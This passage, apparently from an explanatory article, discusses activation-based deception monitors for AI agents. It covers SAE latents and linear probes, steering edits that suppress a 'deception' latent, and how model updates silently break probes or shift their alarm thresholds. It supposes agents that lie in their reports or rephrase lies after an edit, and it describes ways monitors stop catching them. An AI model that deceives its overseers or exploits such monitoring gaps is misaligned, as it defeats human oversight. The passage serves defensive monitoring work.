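The company might instead want the alarm to trigger an edit that suppresses the latent. It would then need evidence that the edit controls the agent's behavior, including a comparison with simpler edits. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark on controlling the language of a model's answers, where a direction computed directly from activations scored 84.5 and one computed from SAE latents scored 42.3. The two used different layers, so the gap may not come entirely from the SAE. The company would also have to check that the edited agent becomes more honest and doesn't just phrase the same lies differently.

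### Rechecking after an update

A monitor that passes these tests can still fail when the model changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested probes trained on a model's original activations. Most probes still worked when the model's weights were stored at lower precision, but finetuning a small set of added parameters often made the probes unreliable. The updated model usually still contained the information, but that information no longer lined up with the direction the probe read.

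Sometimes a model update makes only a probe's threshold wrong. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), retraining the probe after an update typically changed its AUC by no more than 0.01, but the old threshold no longer gave the intended false-alarm rate.

Suppose that, in the earlier example with normal curves, an update lowers every session's score by half a standard deviation. The sessions keep the same ranking, so the AUC doesn't change. But at the old threshold, recall falls from 95% to 87% and the false alarm rate falls from 1% to about 0.2%. The company would see fewer alarms and might conclude that the new model is more honest. If the scores rose by the same amount, the false alarm rate would increase to 3.4%, which reviewers would notice at once.

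Updating a model doesn't always make its monitors less accurate. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* compared a probe trained on the original model with one trained on the model after further training, and found no meaningful difference in how much deception went undetected. But a company can't tell whether an update has harmed a monitor without measuring, so *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* recommends rechecking monitors by default whenever the weights change. If a monitor needs repair, it suggests first realigning the activations, which requires no labels, and retraining with labels only if that fails.

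These studies tested probes, so applying their advice to SAE latents is an inference. A latent has an additional weakness because the rest of its dictionary was also trained on the old model. With a TopK SAE, for example, a model update could strengthen other latents and push the "deception" latent below the cutoff even if its own value stayed the same.

After each model update, the company should therefore reset the threshold using honest sessions, remeasure recall on the known lies, and repeat the comparison with a retrained linear probe. If it uses the latent to explain actions or edits it to change them, it also has to repeat the ablation and steering tests, because the latent may still activate on lies in the new model but no longer affect the reports the model writes.
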